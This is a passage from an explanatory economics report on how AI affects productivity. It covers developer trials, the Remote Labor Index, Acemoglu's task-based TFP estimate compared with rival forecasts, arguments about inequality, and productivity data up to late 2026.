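METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero.

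These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much more. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks like the one in the first Copilot experiment.

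The table gives the programming results in the same units. A minus sign in the last column means developers got less done per hour.

| Trial | Work | Change in time | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One toy web server | 56% less | +126% |
| Paradis and colleagues | One realistic task at Google | 21% less | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 21% less | +26% |
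| Becker and colleagues | Mature open-source projects, early 2025 | 19% more | −16% |
| METR, returning developers | Open-source projects, from August 2025 | 18% less | +22% |
| METR, new recruits | Open-source projects, from August 2025 | 4% less | +4% |

### How far the boundary has moved

The BCG study's frontier is that of a model from early 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside it when a new model comes out. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one measure of how much has changed since. It is a test built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis, most of them bought from the freelancers who had done them. Half the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours.

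An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at its high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the other models in that comparison scored 18% to 21%.

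The index measures AI working alone, with nobody correcting it along the way, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require contact with other people. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that AI can now complete far more work unaided, but the index doesn't measure how often someone working with the same model would notice its mistakes, as the consultants needed to do in the brand case.

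## How did these results become estimates for the whole economy?

Economists combined the time savings from the early experiments with estimates of how much of the economy AI could affect. In the best-known attempt, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. TFP rises when an economy produces more with the same labor and capital. Other forecasts were far higher. Goldman Sachs, for example, expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to US productivity growth every year for a decade.

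### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu relied on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of GDP those tasks account for, multiplied by the average cost saving on them:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. The economy can then produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. Even a very good tool has little direct effect on total output if it helps with only a few tasks.

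The formula ignores later adjustments, such as bookkeepers moving into other work. This is reasonable if markets are competitive and the changes are small, because workers and machines are then already close to their most valuable uses, and moving a few of them adds little. For very large changes, the formula is only a rough guide.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu estimated the share of GDP affected using a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could do. He counted a task as exposed if he judged that AI could do more than half of it. Exposed tasks made up 20% of US work, weighted by wages, and he assumed that they made up the same share of GDP.

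Firms won't use AI for an exposed task if it costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, but they studied only computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied their figure to all AI because he had no equivalent for language models. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step".

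For the cost saving, he assumed that AI cuts labor costs on the affected tasks by 27%. Labor accounts for 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so total costs fall by 14.4%. The whole calculation takes three lines:

- Share of GDP affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- Average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

GDP would rise by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment. Acemoglu estimated that GDP would increase by about 1.16% over the decade, or up to 1.56% with a large investment boom.

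The 27% is the mean of results from two of the early studies, the 40% that Noy and Zhang found for writers and the 14% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported for support agents. Acemoglu ignored changes in quality. He also left the Copilot experiment out of his main estimate because few other tasks suit AI as well as a standard piece of code. As a check, he added its 55.8%, which raised the labor saving to 36% and the TFP gain to 0.89%. He did not use the BCG study, although its working paper came out in 2023.

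### Hard tasks

Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily. In his terms, an easy task has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. One example is writing code that either runs or crashes. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on many details of the patient's history, and there may be no reliable record of which past diagnoses were right. A model then has to learn from what doctors usually do, so it will tend to perform like an average doctor.

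His research assistant classified a sample of 500 exposed tasks as easy or hard by hand, and the two of them used this sample to train an algorithm that sorted all 4,089. The algorithm classified about 73% of exposed work as easy. Easy tasks that AI will affect within ten years therefore make up 3.3% of GDP, and hard ones 1.3%.

Nobody had measured the saving on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7%, half the figure for support agents. He reasoned that savings had already fallen from 56% for simple code to 40% for short documents and 14% for customer support, and that hard tasks would come lower still. Multiplied by labor's share of costs, 7% becomes 3.7%:

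(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%

The BCG brand case is the closest any of the four studies came to a hard task. Consultants with AI finished it 18% to 30% faster, well above the 7% saving Acemoglu assumed for hard tasks, but they gave more than twice as many wrong answers, so a firm that counted the cost of mistakes might save nothing. If the saving on hard tasks were zero, Acemoglu's estimate would fall only from 0.53% to 0.48%.

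The brand case could matter more for the 23% profitable share. Handing a task to AI is not profitable if AI makes costly errors on it, even if the work goes faster. If such tasks were common enough to cut the share to 15%, the main estimate would drop from 0.66% to 0.43%.

### Does it matter which experiments he averaged?

The 27% is an average of two different measures. The 40% for writers is a time saving, while the 14% for support agents is an output gain, equivalent to a time saving of about 12%. Acemoglu's formula uses the fall in labor cost, so time savings are the right measure. The table shows how his result changes when the units are consistent and when the average includes other studies. Only the first row comes from his paper. The other rows use his formula and change only the average.

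| Figures averaged | Labor saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Writers 40%, support agents 14% | 27.0% | 0.66% |
| The same two studies, both as time savings | 26.1% | 0.64% |
| Writers 40%, support agents 14%, BCG 25.1% | 26.4% | 0.65% |
| The same three studies, all as time savings | 25.8% | 0.63% |
| All four studies, all as time savings | 33.3% | 0.82% |

The choice of experiments changes the estimated gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by about a fifth of a percentage point over ten years. Even if AI did all the labor on the affected tasks for free, the formula would give a TFP gain of only 2.5%, because those tasks make up 4.6% of GDP. But doubling that share would double the estimate, and the share could plausibly be several times higher.

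Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, argues instead that most of the disagreement comes from different figures for how much AI speeds up work. Adhikari compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic's Economic Index, which is based on data about how people use AI. Both put the affected share of wages at 18% to 20%. But people in the experiments worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. As a result, Acemoglu estimates 0.06 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the estimate from the Economic Index is 0.7 to 1.2 points.

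Faster work can't explain the whole gap if Acemoglu's other inputs stay the same. Working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which in his formula raises TFP by 2.2% over a decade, or about 0.2 points a year. To reach 0.7 points a year, AI would also have to spread to more of the exposed tasks, or the formula would have to count the gain as extra output instead of saved cost. People also tend to use AI for the tasks they expect it to speed up, so usage data may overstate the gain on exposed tasks in general.

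### Estimates with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side. Aghion and Bunel treated 60% of tasks as exposed and half of those as profitable, so AI affects 30% of GDP. That larger share alone would make their estimate about 6.5 times Acemoglu's, and their larger cost saving multiplies it by another 1.6. They used a labor saving of 40%, no more than Noy and Zhang found for writing.

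A smaller disagreement is about how to read one set of scores. Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, started from the same task data as Acemoglu but found that 40% of GDP was exposed, twice Acemoglu's estimate. The group published Arnon's estimate in 2025 in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*.

Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the bands from 0 to 1. Tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of scored 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read this score as exactly 50% and left those tasks out, so he counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, although he had meant to include everything above half. With 40% instead of 20%, and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's formula gives 1.3%.

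Arnon kept the 23% figure for profitable tasks and assumed a labor saving of 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. He based the 25% on seven studies, including all four early ones, though his list mixes time savings with output gains. He then spread the gain over time, using the adoption of personal computers, the internet and cloud computing as a guide. He estimated that TFP would be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

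Filippucci, Gal and Schief made their estimate at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that carries out economic research. It falls between Acemoglu's estimate and the one by Aghion and Bunel. Cunningham (2025) lists it as 0.25% to 0.6% of extra growth a year, or very roughly 2.5% to 6% over a decade.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Anthropic's economists (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) present three scenarios instead of a forecast. They chose the inputs to cover the range of published predictions and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32% in the extreme one.

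Converted to percentages, the cost savings from AI assumed in the three scenarios are about 26%, 36% and 55% per task, all within the range of time savings in the four early studies. The assumed share of work affected varies much more, from 4% to 30%.

| Estimate | Share of work affected | Saving on that work | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Arnon | Just under 10%, rising to 15% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
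| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% | 6.8% over ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% over six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% over six years |

### New tasks and faster science

Acemoglu's formula covers savings on work that people already do. Critics object that electricity and the internet also raised productivity by creating new products and new kinds of work, and that AI could speed up research, which would raise productivity everywhere.

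Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could matter more than cost savings. He left them out partly because they are hard to measure. He also thinks that AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, so useful new tasks will appear slowly without new policies and institutions. Some new tasks may also be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In a calculation he calls very speculative, such activities add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

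Acemoglu left out scientific advances because he thought large ones were unlikely within ten years. That reason looks weaker in 2026. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is far more than Acemoglu's estimate allows for.

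Economists disagree about how soon faster research would affect the economy. Aghion told a conference in Shanghai in September 2026 that new ideas could add at least 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, on top of the 0.68 points he expects from cheaper tasks, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体's report *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026). Korinek and colleagues find a much smaller effect by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1%, because research still depends on physical work that AI can't do. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways better research could speed up automation.

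### Why skill leveling might not reduce inequality

Acemoglu also argues that without new tasks, AI could widen the pay gap between skilled and less skilled workers even where it narrows the gap in their performance, as it did among writers and support agents.

His argument depends on who does which work. Suppose skilled workers do 1.5 times as much simple work per hour as less skilled workers, and three times as much complex work. (The numbers are invented.) At first, both groups do simple tasks, and only skilled workers do complex ones. Employers can hire either group for simple tasks, so skilled workers earn 1.5 times as much.

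AI then makes everyone faster at simple tasks and helps less skilled workers most, so skilled workers are now only 1.2 times as productive at those tasks. If demand for simple work doesn't grow as fast as output per worker, its price falls and employers need fewer people to do it. Skilled workers all move to complex tasks, where they are three times as productive as less skilled workers. If there is still too little simple work for the less skilled workers, some of them have to move too. Both groups are then doing complex tasks, and competition sets their pay by how productive they are at them, so skilled workers earn three times as much.

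This shows only that greater inequality is possible. Acemoglu estimated the effects for 500 groups of US workers and found that inequality between them would barely change, with the standard deviation of log wages rising from 0.35 to 0.36. AI affects work across the pay scale more evenly than earlier automation did. But he still expects owners of capital to gain more than workers, and the wages of some women with little education to fall slightly.

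### What the data show so far

By late 2026, AI had clearly raised spending in the US economy, but its effect on productivity was hard to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure extra demand, not whether workers who use AI produce more. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

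Furman had been more specific in July. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he put US labor productivity growth at 2.1% a year since late 2019 and thought AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total. If he is right, AI has already produced roughly half the rise in output per worker that Acemoglu expected over a decade. But this is an informed guess, and other economists see a smaller effect. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD says that TFP did not drive productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 and, by his calculation, fell in 2026.

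In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If AI were responsible for the pickup, the industries that use it most should have gained the most, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they have not. It attributes the productivity growth more to falling hours worked than to rising output.

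Small effects in 2026 don't show which forecast is right, because most of the forecasts put the gains later. Arnon, for example, projected that AI would add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.18 points in 2030. Furman also told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, while some others are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it.

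Acemoglu has not revised his estimate much. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. Acemoglu said very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can, and he doubted this was near. In November 2026, the MIT Stone Center still listed his original inputs, including the 27% from experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.
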